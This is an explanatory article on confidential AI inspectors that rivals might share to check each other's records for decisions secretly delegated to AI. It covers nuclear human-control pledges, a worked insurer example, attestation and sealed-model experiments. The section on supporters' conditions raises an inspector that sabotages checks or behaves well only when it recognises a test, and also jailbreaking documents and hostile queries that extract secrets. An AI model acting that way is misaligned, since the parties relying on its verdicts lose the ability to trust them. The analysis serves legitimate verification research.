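# Confidential AI inspectors: checking rivals' internal records for decisions secretly handed to AI

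## Hidden delegation and the idea of a confidential inspector

A confidential AI inspector is a proposed way for two rival firms or governments to check that each is keeping a promise to leave certain decisions to people. The rivals would choose an AI system that both trust. It would read each organisation's emails, tickets (the entries in which staff log and pass on work) and decision records, and report only whether that organisation had kept the agreement. There is no public record of rivals using such an inspector.

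A covered decision is one that the agreement requires a human to make. Hidden delegation means letting an AI make a covered decision while the records make it appear that a human did. Using AI is not in itself a breach, because an official who reads a model's recommendation, weighs it and is free to reject it is still making the decision. Nominal approval is a human sign-off that had no real influence on the decision. It is a problem because it can look exactly like genuine approval in the records.

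### Why rivals would promise, and why they would doubt each other

A party that hands important decisions to AI may lose control of them, and its rival may also suffer from the AI's mistakes. The danger is starkest in nuclear warning. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system falsely indicated an incoming American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Both superpowers had reason to be glad that a person assessed the warning before any response. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as a warning about relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

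Yet neither side wants to be the only one holding back. Su and colleagues also warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to build more automation and AI into its nuclear forces. Firms face similar pressure from competitors. A firm that pays people to do slowly what a competitor's software does in seconds has higher costs, and may lose customers and the revenue it needs to pay those people.

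Both rivals would benefit from a mutual promise if each could trust the other to keep it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other does, each player gains by cheating, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want.

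Suppose, for illustration, that each side scores 3 if both keep humans deciding and 1 if both delegate to AI. If only one delegates, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side then scores one point more by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both delegate and both score 1. Now add a check that catches hidden delegation with probability *p*, after which the rival delegates too and the cheat's score drops to 1. Cheating against an honest rival now has an expected score of 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. This is below 3 when *p* exceeds one third, so even an imperfect check can make honesty the better choice. If the check sometimes accused honest parties, the expected score for honesty would fall below 3, and the check would have to catch more of the cheats.

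Even a modest check of this sort is hard to build. Satellites can watch missile silos because silos are large and fixed, but an AI decision leaves no physical trace that an outsider could photograph, and anyone can attribute it to a human. Harack and colleagues note that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what computations another state is running. They place more hope in cooperative schemes centred on AI chips, and think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable.

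Even a full account of the computation would not settle whether there was hidden delegation. It might show that a model produced a recommendation at 14:02, but not whether the person who signed at 14:05 had thought about it. The evidence on that point, if there is any, lies in how the organisation works: who saw what, who objected, and what happened when they did. This is why there is interest in reading internal records. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) makes a related observation about armed forces, where AI's consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model".

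The promise is also a negative one, that no AI made any of the covered decisions. An inspector can disprove it with a single counterexample but cannot prove it, however many clean files they read. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

Governments have already made a promise of roughly this kind. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported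 that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

It was a real step for Beijing. Only two months earlier, a summit on military AI in Seoul had adopted a non-binding declaration with much the same principle, and China had not signed it, Fortune (2024) reported. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had laid the groundwork, and human control of nuclear launch decisions was one area of agreement that emerged from them, according to Brookings (2025).

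The United States has kept this principle under a new president. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that the Trump administration restated in May 2026 that the United States would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for carrying out presidential decisions on nuclear use. It also cites a Chinese white paper of November 2025 that called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of all relevant weapons systems. Requiring humans to take responsibility is weaker than requiring them to make the decision, since a commander can answer for a choice that a machine made.

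In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and went beyond nuclear weapons, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This wording is broader than that of 2024 but weaker, because a human can be involved in an operation without controlling it. Bessent also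 referred in one sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of this amounts to a formal commitment. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally renounced one. They also do not agree on terms. The Arms Control Association distinguishes between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Under a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human on the loop can stop the machine, but the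 machine can attack without the human's input. If one government takes "human control" to mean in the loop and the other takes it to mean on the loop, they can disagree about whether the same weapon violates a promise to keep human control.

Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight. That gap matters because AI may shape a decision long before anyone takes it, by sorting the warning data or ranking the options. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the ground that international law does not clearly define them. The American and Chinese experts in the unofficial talks did try to settle their vocabulary. They produced two parallel glossaries, one for each team, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

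Verification has made even less progress. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. In November the Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For now, an inspector with access to every file in Washington and Beijing would have no agreed standard to apply. Conditions for arms control are also poor in general. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, Perry World House thinks there may be more room for cooperation on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems than in other parts of either field.

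### The parties, the verdict and the price in secrets

A check on hidden delegation involves three roles. The inspected party is the organisation whose records the inspector reads. The inspector is an AI system that outputs only a verdict. The relying party is the rival that receives the verdict and acts on it. In a mutual agreement, each organisation is the inspected party for its own records and the relying party for the other's.

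The verdict takes one of three values:

- **compliant**: the inspector found that humans made the covered decisions, as the agreement requires;
- **not compliant**: it found that they did not;
- **could not determine**: the records did not support either finding.

The last value, "could not determine", keeps the inspector from guessing. Without it, the inspector would have to either accuse or clear a party even when files were missing or ambiguous. But it also gives a party with something to hide a reason to keep sparse records. An agreement therefore has to specify what happens after a "could not determine" result and how many times in a row a party may receive one.

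The output is this narrow because, in all verification, a check that reveals more also exposes more secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. A state has to be open to demonstrate compliance, but it believes that this openness will make it less safe. Firms face the same problem with trade secrets.

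Inspections for hidden delegation are especially likely to expose secrets. An inspector can count missiles by looking at them, but finding out who really made a decision may require reading the argument that led to it, which is often the most sensitive thing an organisation owns. A confidential inspector could read a great deal of this material and give the relying party only one of three answers. But because the relying party would see none of the evidence, it could not judge for itself whether the verdict was right, and its doubts about the rival would become doubts about the inspector.

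### Insurers A and B

In a worked example, two competing insurers, A and B, agree that a named human with real power to overrule the AI must decide every claim denial above $10,000. Each makes 10,000 such denials a quarter, refusing more than $100 million in claims. Each holds 1,000,000 internal records for the quarter: emails, chat messages, tickets, claim files, model outputs and approval logs.

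Both have reasons to sign, because the whole industry might well face lawsuits and new regulation if one insurer's AI wrongly refused thousands of sick or injured customers. But they also have reasons to cheat. An insurer that let its AI decide and had a manager click "approve" would save most of the cost of human review, and each of its 10,000 files would still carry a manager's name.

Suppose B wants to check A. B could send its own staff to read all of A's records. At one record a minute, this would take about 16,700 hours every quarter, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Long before they finished, B's staff would know A's fraud rules, settlement tactics, legal advice and customers' medical histories.

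Reading only a sample of A's files would save B time but protect few of A's secrets. If B's staff read the complete files on 100 denials, they would see only 1% of the covered decisions. But they would learn how A handles all the rest from one memo in those files that gives the score above which A treats a claim as suspected fraud. A would refuse such access, as B would in A's place. If B asks for nothing, it has to take A's word.

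### Four positions and what divides them

One answer is to trust an AI that both insurers would choose and test together, and whose verdicts both would accept. Another is to trust the sealed environment, the hardware and software that limit what enters and leaves the inspector and erase what it has read, so that less depends on the AI's own discretion. Others would rather rely on people whom both sides accept, such as a clean team (a walled-off group that may see a competitor's secrets but pass on only approved conclusions) or a special master (a neutral person whom a court appoints for a task such as reviewing disputed documents). Opponents of the whole idea would refuse to hand verification to AI, arguing that acting on a machine's verdict about who made a decision also lets a machine decide.

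These positions overlap in practice. An AI could do the reading inside a sealed environment while a person signs the verdict. They part over a set of questions, several of which are open to evidence:

- Can A's records show who made a denial, when an AI's draft and a human's signature sit in the same file?
- How many violations would a machine find among a million records, how often would it accuse an honest insurer, and how much should B conclude from "compliant"?
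- Could A write documents that mislead the inspector?
- Could A move its real decisions to phone calls and private chats, leaving records that are accurate but incomplete?
- Who trains and audits the inspector, and how would either insurer know that the other had not tampered with it?
- How much could B learn about A's business from the verdicts alone?
- How could A contest "not compliant" if the evidence has to stay secret?
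- Does the law let an insurer open its employees' messages and its lawyers' advice to a check made for a competitor's benefit?

The answers affect some positions more than others. If internal records cannot show who decided, human intermediaries would fail as well as the AI, because they would be reading the same files. If a rival can secretly alter the inspector, the case for a jointly chosen AI is weakened most. A sealed environment can help keep A's secrets from B, but it does not correct a mistaken verdict.

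## The case for an AI inspector that rivals trust jointly

Anyone who inspects a rival learns its secrets, and a human inspector will remember them. Even after signing a confidentiality agreement, an auditor from insurer B would still know the score above which insurer A suspects fraud. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider the tension between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control. Supporters of a jointly trusted AI think it could ease this problem, because the parties can erase what an AI has read.

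An AI inspector could also read every record. If it took ten seconds per record, 1,000 copies working in parallel would finish A's million records in under three hours, compared with about 16,700 hours for B's staff.

Ordinary software is fast too, but it only looks for what its programmers anticipated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare three ways of testing a party's claims about how it uses AI chips. Hard-coded tests require a lot of foresight. Human auditors can devise new tests as they go, but they need to see intermediate results, which may reveal secrets. An agreement could limit what they see, even to a single yes or no, but that would leave them little to follow up. AI auditors could follow up on intermediate results and then have their memories wiped. Baker and colleagues add that it is unclear when AI agents will be capable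 and reliable enough, and that using them would raise logistical and cybersecurity problems.

Skilled human inspectors are also hard to recruit. According to AMC Insights (2026), inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the forefront of AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Insurers would have less trouble recruiting, since experienced claims managers earn far less than these engineers. AMC Insights also points out that an inspector can establish whether sarin is present, whereas deciding whether an AI capability is dangerous takes judgement. Inspecting insurers would take judgement too, because the inspector would have to decide whether a manager's approval was genuine.

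Finally, rivals can examine an AI before they rely on it. The researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that AI could be more transparent than humans, so that people could verify to one another how it works. A and B could test their inspector on hundreds of mock archives containing known violations and then use identical copies of it on each other, which they could not do with a human inspector.

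### How the proposal developed

Shulman's interview is an early discussion of how adversaries could come to trust the same model, though it mainly concerns AI advisers rather than inspectors of a rival's files. He expected the problem to be fairly easy once AI was mature, because each side could train its own system from textbook knowledge. It is harder before then, when one side is well ahead and does not want to hand over the model that gives it its bargaining power. The other side would also have to worry about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model's makers can train into it.

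His partial answer was that checking an argument can be easier than finding it. The weaker side could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger side's AI, under rules that make lies hard to sustain. He did not think this would be as good as a model both sides fully trusted.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, applied the idea to inspection. They proposed that an AI could do a large amount of work on sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. Their example was an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together and use to test each other's AI models. Joint design would give each country some confidence that the bot was competent and would not leak the country's secrets.

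In their November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such work as medium and thought it would take one to four years, or until late 2028 at the longest. For agreements that governments might need sooner, they put more weight on whistleblowers and interviews, which do not depend on new technology.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is closer to the insurers' problem because it deals with an organisation's internal documents. It catalogues 28 mechanisms governments could use to enforce a ban on research that would advance the most powerful AI. In one of them, an AI screens all the code, and possibly the experiment logs and research documents, at organisations that might do such research. The AI reports only findings that bear on compliance, such as code that implements a new training algorithm.

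Scher also considers resident human auditors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A lighter option is to make organisations keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Organisations would probably accept this more readily than resident auditors, but it gives weaker evidence. He concludes that automated methods, with human review when needed, would be the best way to monitor organisations that have declared themselves. To find secret projects, he would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, since a screening system can only read what it has access to.

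This literature is small, and Scher wrote or co-wrote two of the three papers. All three survey options, and none reports a trial of an inspector.

### Forethought's confidential monitoring

The most complete sketch of an inspector that reads one organisation's files for another comes from the research organisation Forethought. In its 2026 proposal, an inspection would go as follows:

1. The two organisations jointly contract an AI auditor and specify the questions it must answer.
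2. The auditor reviews all of the inspected party's data.
3. It asks for anything that seems important and may be missing.
4. It writes a report with its conclusions. The report also states how satisfied the auditor is that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort its findings.
5. Both organisations receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete the data.

As it reads, the auditor would form hypotheses, assess how strongly each piece of evidence supports them, and search the data further to test those still in doubt. In more ambitious versions, the parties would not need to trust whoever runs the auditor, because they could verify the hardware. Robot inspectors might also visit offices and interview employees.

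The statement about access matters because an auditor that saw only half the files could truthfully report that it found no violations, which would badly mislead the relying party. An inspector limited to three verdicts cannot include such a statement, so it would have to answer "could not determine" whenever its access was too poor. The relying party would then not know whether files had gone missing by accident or someone had tampered with them. The fuller report is more useful but also reveals more.

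Forethought considers this one of the more technically difficult of its coordination proposals, because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. With low confidence, it suggests some early applications. An auditor could check that the documents a party withheld in a lawsuit were privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. It could also confirm to investors that a company is viable without showing them detailed accounts, or that a product is ethically sourced without naming the suppliers. Each of these would be easier to check than hidden delegation, since most of the evidence would be in documents rather than in somebody's mind.

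Forethought doubts that companies will build such systems on their own, because the upfront costs may be large and many of the benefits would go to others. It sees a role for philanthropic and government funding. It also warns that confidential coordination tools could help firms fix prices, which is an obvious worry when two competing insurers share an AI inspector.

A companion proposal, which Forethought calls structured transparency for democratic oversight, would apply to public institutions. Structured transparency is a framework for letting a chosen party learn one agreed fact from data and nothing else. Here an oversight body would use AI to compare an institution's public statements with its internal records. Forethought suggests this might prevent harms like the British Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

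Rivals would agree to confidential monitoring, while the law might require an institution to open its records to the oversight system. The oversight system would flag the type and severity of each irregularity rather than give only a verdict, and in the simpler version people would review the most important ones. Forethought thinks decent reliability at this task is already possible. Confidential monitoring has to meet a higher standard because it must work even when the organisation is manipulating the data.

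In one respect, though, the oversight proposal is closer to the insurers' agreement. It would flag, among other things, decisions that break an institution's normal procedures, including denials that no human really decided on. It could also be tested on old cases whose records are now public. Forethought suggests the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

### When the rule is about who decides

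Most of these proposals concern AI development or deals in general. A rule about who makes a decision changes the inspector's job in several ways.

To investigate a denied claim, the inspector has to connect the AI's recommendation to the manager's edits, the time of the approval and whatever colleagues wrote about it, whereas a single file of code can violate a research ban. This strengthens the case for reading everything, since the most revealing message may not mention any particular claim. It also makes the work harder, because the inspector has to infer what the manager was thinking. Verifiers of AI development could instead rerun part of a computation and compare the results with what the developer declared, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

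The inspector must also look for covered decisions that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI chip use into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Inspecting A requires both kinds of check. Even if a human had carefully considered all 10,000 denials on A's list, A might have let its AI refuse other large claims and recorded them as "withdrawn by customer".

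Baker and colleagues leave open, as a separate problem, whether any particular technical rule would achieve its purpose. A and B cannot put that problem off, because their agreement requires a human "with real power to overrule the AI" and no log records real power. They have to turn the phrase into questions they can answer with evidence, such as whether the manager had time to read the file, whether managers ever rejected the AI's advice, and whether anyone punished them for doing so.

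### One inspection of insurer A

Suppose A and B have agreed on such questions. Under their contract, a single denial without a genuine human decision makes the quarter "not compliant".

A gives the inspector its 1,000,000 records. The inspector first checks whether they are complete. It compares the 10,000 denials with A's payment ledger and finds that 60 have no approval log. It also finds 300 other claims above $10,000 that A closed as withdrawn, without payment. It asks for the missing logs and the customers' letters. A supplies both, and the letters confirm that the customers withdrew. If A had refused, the inspector might have had to report "could not determine".

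Next the inspector looks at how managers made their decisions. One manager approved 120 denials in an afternoon, a few seconds apart. A hard-coded test for hasty approvals would have counted every one as a violation. The inspector searches for an explanation and finds the manager's notes from two days earlier, which give her reasons for each of the 120 denials. She had made her decisions on Tuesday and entered them on Thursday.

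A second manager spent about four minutes on each file, enough to pass most tests for haste, but he approved all 350 denials the AI recommended to him. Managers elsewhere in A rejected about one recommendation in twelve. If he had rejected recommendations at that rate, and each case were independent, the probability of no rejections would be (11/12)<sup>350</sup>, or less than one in a trillion.

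A 1% sample would probably have missed this pattern. It would have included only three or four of his files, and a manager who rejected one recommendation in twelve would have about a 75% chance of approving all of them.

There could still be an innocent explanation, such as an unusually weak batch of claims. The inspector compares his claims with those of other teams and finds them no weaker. It then finds a message in which a director told him to stop reversing the AI's denials. He therefore had no real power to overrule the AI, and his sign-offs were nominal.

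B receives the verdict "not compliant" but does not learn the director's name or anything about A's fraud rules. The inspector's copy of the records is then deleted, and A keeps the originals. If the director had given his instruction by phone, the inspector would have found the suspicious run of approvals but no message explaining it, and might have had to answer "could not determine".

### The conditions its supporters set

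This inspection went well because the example assumed a good inspector. Scher and Thiergart don't take one for granted in their own proposal, and say that AI-enabled verification depends on making systems competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries. In a later paper, Scher sets much the same conditions and adds that outside inspectors must be able to verify that the right review happens every time it should.

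Competence is the easiest of these to test, because A and B can hide violations in mock archives and count how many the inspector finds. The tools have also advanced. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues could not say when AI auditors would be good enough, and by June 2026 Scher could cite growing use of commercial AI code reviewers. But those products mostly look for bugs and security flaws, and the programmers who use them usually want the problems found.

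The rival being inspected controls the documents that the AI inspector reads and could write some of them to mislead it. Scher and Thiergart say that models will need better resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into dropping its rules.

The inspector might also sabotage the check. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough to do it. As a precaution, the rivals could run an older, simpler model on the same files and investigate any disagreements between the two models. Testing the inspector on mock archives would help less, because a model that recognised the test could behave well until the real inspection. Scher notes that the field lacks evaluation methods that remain reliable as models become more aware of being tested.

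This is a problem for Forethought's plan, which suggests building a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, since a cheating rival might show the inspector a fake archive. But an inspector that can spot a fake archive may also be able to detect when A and B are testing it with a mock one.

The last condition is proof that the review took place. B needs to know that the verdict came from the inspector it agreed to, and that this inspector read A's real records. Otherwise, A could run an altered copy, or none at all, and send B the word "compliant". Forethought suggests exploring ways to show exactly what code is running on a computer in a room with both parties present. That would help establish which inspector was running, but B would still need assurance that the files A loaded were the ones A's staff used.

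## The case for trusting the sealed environment rather than the inspector

Privacy engineers start with the machine the AI runs on rather than with the AI itself. If that machine could send out only one of three verdicts and then erased everything it had read, even an indiscreet AI could do very little harm, so A would not have to trust the inspector to keep quiet. The same hardware can show B which program produced the verdict.

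### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces an agreed standard for who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

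This is hard to achieve by ordinary means. Anyone who receives information can reuse it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. It is also hard to share one fact alone (the bundling problem). A driver's licence, for example, cannot prove its holder's age without also showing a face and a name. An overseer who looks at everything and reports one fact avoids both problems, but somebody then has to watch the overseer, who now knows more than anyone else (the recursive oversight problem). *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, which is that whoever holds information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

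All four problems arise with A's files. The memo containing A's fraud score involves both copying and bundling. An outside auditor of both insurers would learn the secrets of each. A could also rewrite an approval log before anyone else saw it.

Both papers divide the solution into five parts, using the analogy of posting a letter. Current tools handle some parts much better than others.

Input privacy means that a machine can process information without its operator being able to read it, as the postal service carries a sealed envelope. A needs this protection against B and against whoever owns the computers. In practice, it comes from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that runs code the machine's owner cannot read or alter. This method is fairly reliable, barring attacks on the hardware.

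Output privacy means that the recipient cannot infer the underlying data from the result. A letter writer, for example, achieves it by leaving out sensitive matters. A single verdict chosen from three options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is far too little to convey A's fraud rules. B might learn more from many verdicts.

The letter's wax seal stands for output verification, which for B means evidence that the agreed inspector followed the agreed instructions and that nobody changed its verdict afterwards. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip that identifies the code it is running, can provide this evidence, but it only shows that the program ran as specified. That is enough to ensure a sum is right, but not a judgement about whether a manager really made a decision.

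Flow governance concerns who may change the arrangement. Neither insurer alone should be able to reword the inspector's instructions or add a fourth verdict, and software can require both parties' keys for any change. Someone must also keep the list of approved software. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sees a conflict of interest if the organisation under scrutiny keeps this list, and would prefer an independent custodian. The technology for flow governance is ready, but A and B would have to find the custodian.

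Input verification, the counterpart of the letter's signature, would show B that the records are genuine and unedited. Trask and colleagues thought it perhaps the most promising and least used of the technical tools, but their example was a driver's licence, which has a trustworthy issuer, the government. Input verification is the weakest part for A's records because A issues its own emails.

Cryptography can still help a little. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If A had to send B a hash of each day's records, A could not rewrite January's approval logs in March without B finding out. This would not stop A from writing a false log in January.

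*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having software inside a trusted execution environment log in to a bank or email account, fetch the data and pass it to a language model, so the person under examination never handles the data. This works as long as the source does not collude with that person. A bank has little reason to forge statements for a customer, but A controls its own claims system and could make it return anything. The method would work better for A's email if an independent company hosted it.

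Even data from an honest source can mislead. Breckenridge and colleagues had a model rate shoppers' knowledge of electronics from their real Amazon purchases. A cheat could raise the model's average error from 0.45 to 1.24 points on a ten-point scale by adding $20 of well-chosen purchases.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose A and B have agreed on the inspector's code, model and instructions, and have listed the hash of each. The check then goes as follows:

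1. The inspector's software starts inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip computes a hash of the code as it loads.
2. B sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key that the machine's owner cannot extract.
4. B uses the chip maker's public key to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
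5. B compares the hash with the agreed list and looks for its own nonce, which shows that A is not replaying an old statement.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the signed statement as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce). If a line of code changes, the hash changes and the check fails.

A runs the same check before it hands over any records. The protected software also creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the signed statement, so A can encrypt its records in a way that only this copy of the inspector can open. When the inspector finishes, the software hashes the records, the instructions and the verdict, and signs the hashes. B then has evidence that a particular model, under particular instructions, read records with a particular hash and produced the word "compliant".

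In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system of this kind that lets an auditor test an AI model without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the test questions. Each side loads its encrypted material into a protected environment on Amazon's servers, which runs the test and publishes a signed score. Each user session runs in a new environment with blank memory and no permanent storage, so the parties don't have to rely on anyone's assurance that the system has erased their data.

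Their prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's technology could not use graphics chips, which run AI models much faster than ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip, and ran at about one hundredth of the speed. Some newer graphics chips have a protected mode, and Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which protection slows processing by less than 7%.

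Organisations have begun to use sealed environments on material they want to keep secret. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried one, but only with a public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it was testing one of its Gemini models against outside partners' confidential benchmarks, so both sides had something to protect. This is the closest precedent for A and B, although the participants were partners rather than rivals and they were testing a model, not a company's emails.

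All these systems rely on the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can accept the result from the maker it trusts. But every additional machine also holds the secrets, and a flaw in any one machine is enough to leak them.

Two insurers in the same country could probably agree on a manufacturer, but governments would find it harder. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, which make the main technologies in these projects, are all American, and the Chinese government would have reason to doubt a verdict on US government files that relied on an American company's signature. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a chip's design might be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not.

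### Trusted Capable Model Environments

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (January 2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed using an AI model as the trusted third party in such a system. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree in advance on the model, its prompt, what may go in and what may come out. The model must retain nothing between uses, and the parties must be able to verify that the system is following the agreed rules.

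In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the insurers' case, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data as it promised, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted. The business wants to keep its code private. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model examines the code and can output only "YES" or "NO". For A and B, the prompt would contain their agreed questions about who made each denial. The input rules would admit only that quarter's records, and the output rules would allow only the three verdicts.

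Shumailov and colleagues also imagine an extreme version to show what the guarantees would require. The parties build the model into a chip and use radiography to check the chip against its blueprints. They then put it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. They allow the model to answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and cut the power afterwards to wipe its memory. Real hardware fell well short of this when Shumailov and colleagues wrote. They noted that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in their own memory confidential, and that operators had to turn the chips off and on again to be sure of clearing that memory.

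Shumailov and colleagues accept that the scheme exchanges one trusted third party for another, but they argue that the trust is of a different kind. A client has to trust a human intermediary not to reveal a secret, whereas the sealed model has no way to reveal it. This is a good answer to A's worry about secrecy, but it does less for B's worry about accuracy, because restricting what the model can reveal doesn't prevent it from giving a wrong verdict.

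Existing cryptographic methods offer stronger guarantees. Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Suppose two companies want to know how many of five age groups they both sell to. Each writes 1 for a group it sells to and 0 for a group it doesn't, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for one company and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for the other. Multiplying the entries in each position and adding the results gives 1, the number of groups they share. The companies can do this with encrypted values, so neither sees the other's list. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that they know how to colour a map in three colours so that no neighbours match, without showing the colouring. The security of these methods depends on well-studied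 mathematical assumptions and, in some forms of multi-party computation, on the parties not colluding.

Both methods require the question to be written as an exact calculation, and they need more computing as that calculation grows. Nobody knows how to write a formula for whether a director's message took away a manager's power to overrule the AI. A language model is a very large calculation, so the insurers could in theory run one under encryption. But Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token with a model of seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, producing one token for each of A's million records would take nine and a half years. The cryptography would also guarantee only that the model had run correctly, which would give B no more reason to think its judgement was right.

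Shumailov and colleagues say that their own guarantees are heuristic, meaning that they rest on how the model and hardware behave in practice, which engineers can test but cannot derive from a mathematical assumption. Part of the problem will remain however good the technology becomes, because human language is imprecise. To prove that a verdict is correct, A and B would first need an exact definition of a correct verdict, and the phrase "real power to overrule the AI" does not provide one.

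They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a problem that has exact answers. It checked three-colourings of 1,000 random networks and was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid, but it accepted only 14% of the valid ones. It did better when they asked it to write a program to do the checking. The model dates from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the score is a poor guide to what an inspector could do now, though a better score would still be a test result rather than a proof.

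### Duddu and He's working version

In 2026, Duddu and He built what they describe as the first full implementation of the idea. They ran three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B) in a trusted execution environment with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

In tests, a sealed environment alone was not enough to protect secrets when the model could answer in free text. Without further protection, the models revealed secrets in response to about half to all of the hostile queries, depending on the model and the task. The hardware stopped outsiders from looking in, but anyone allowed to ask questions could get the model to repeat what it had read.

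Duddu and He therefore added two defences. One is latent adversarial training, which targets word-for-word leaks. During training, a simulated attacker adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it as likely as possible to reveal the protected words, and the model learns to withhold them anyway. The training also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, so it remains useful. The other is an output monitor, a separate model that checks each answer for secrets, including paraphrased ones. If it finds any, the system rewrites the answer without them.

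They tested the system on three tasks. In the document task, one party asked questions about another's private text. In the set task, several parties learned which categories of item appeared in all their private collections. In the database task, the system answered questions from 1,000 private passages. The table gives the range of accuracy and leakage across the three models, with and without the two defences. Accuracy is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Leakage is the share of answers to hostile queries that revealed protected information, directly or in paraphrase.

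| Task | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences | Leakage without defences | Leakage with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Set | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

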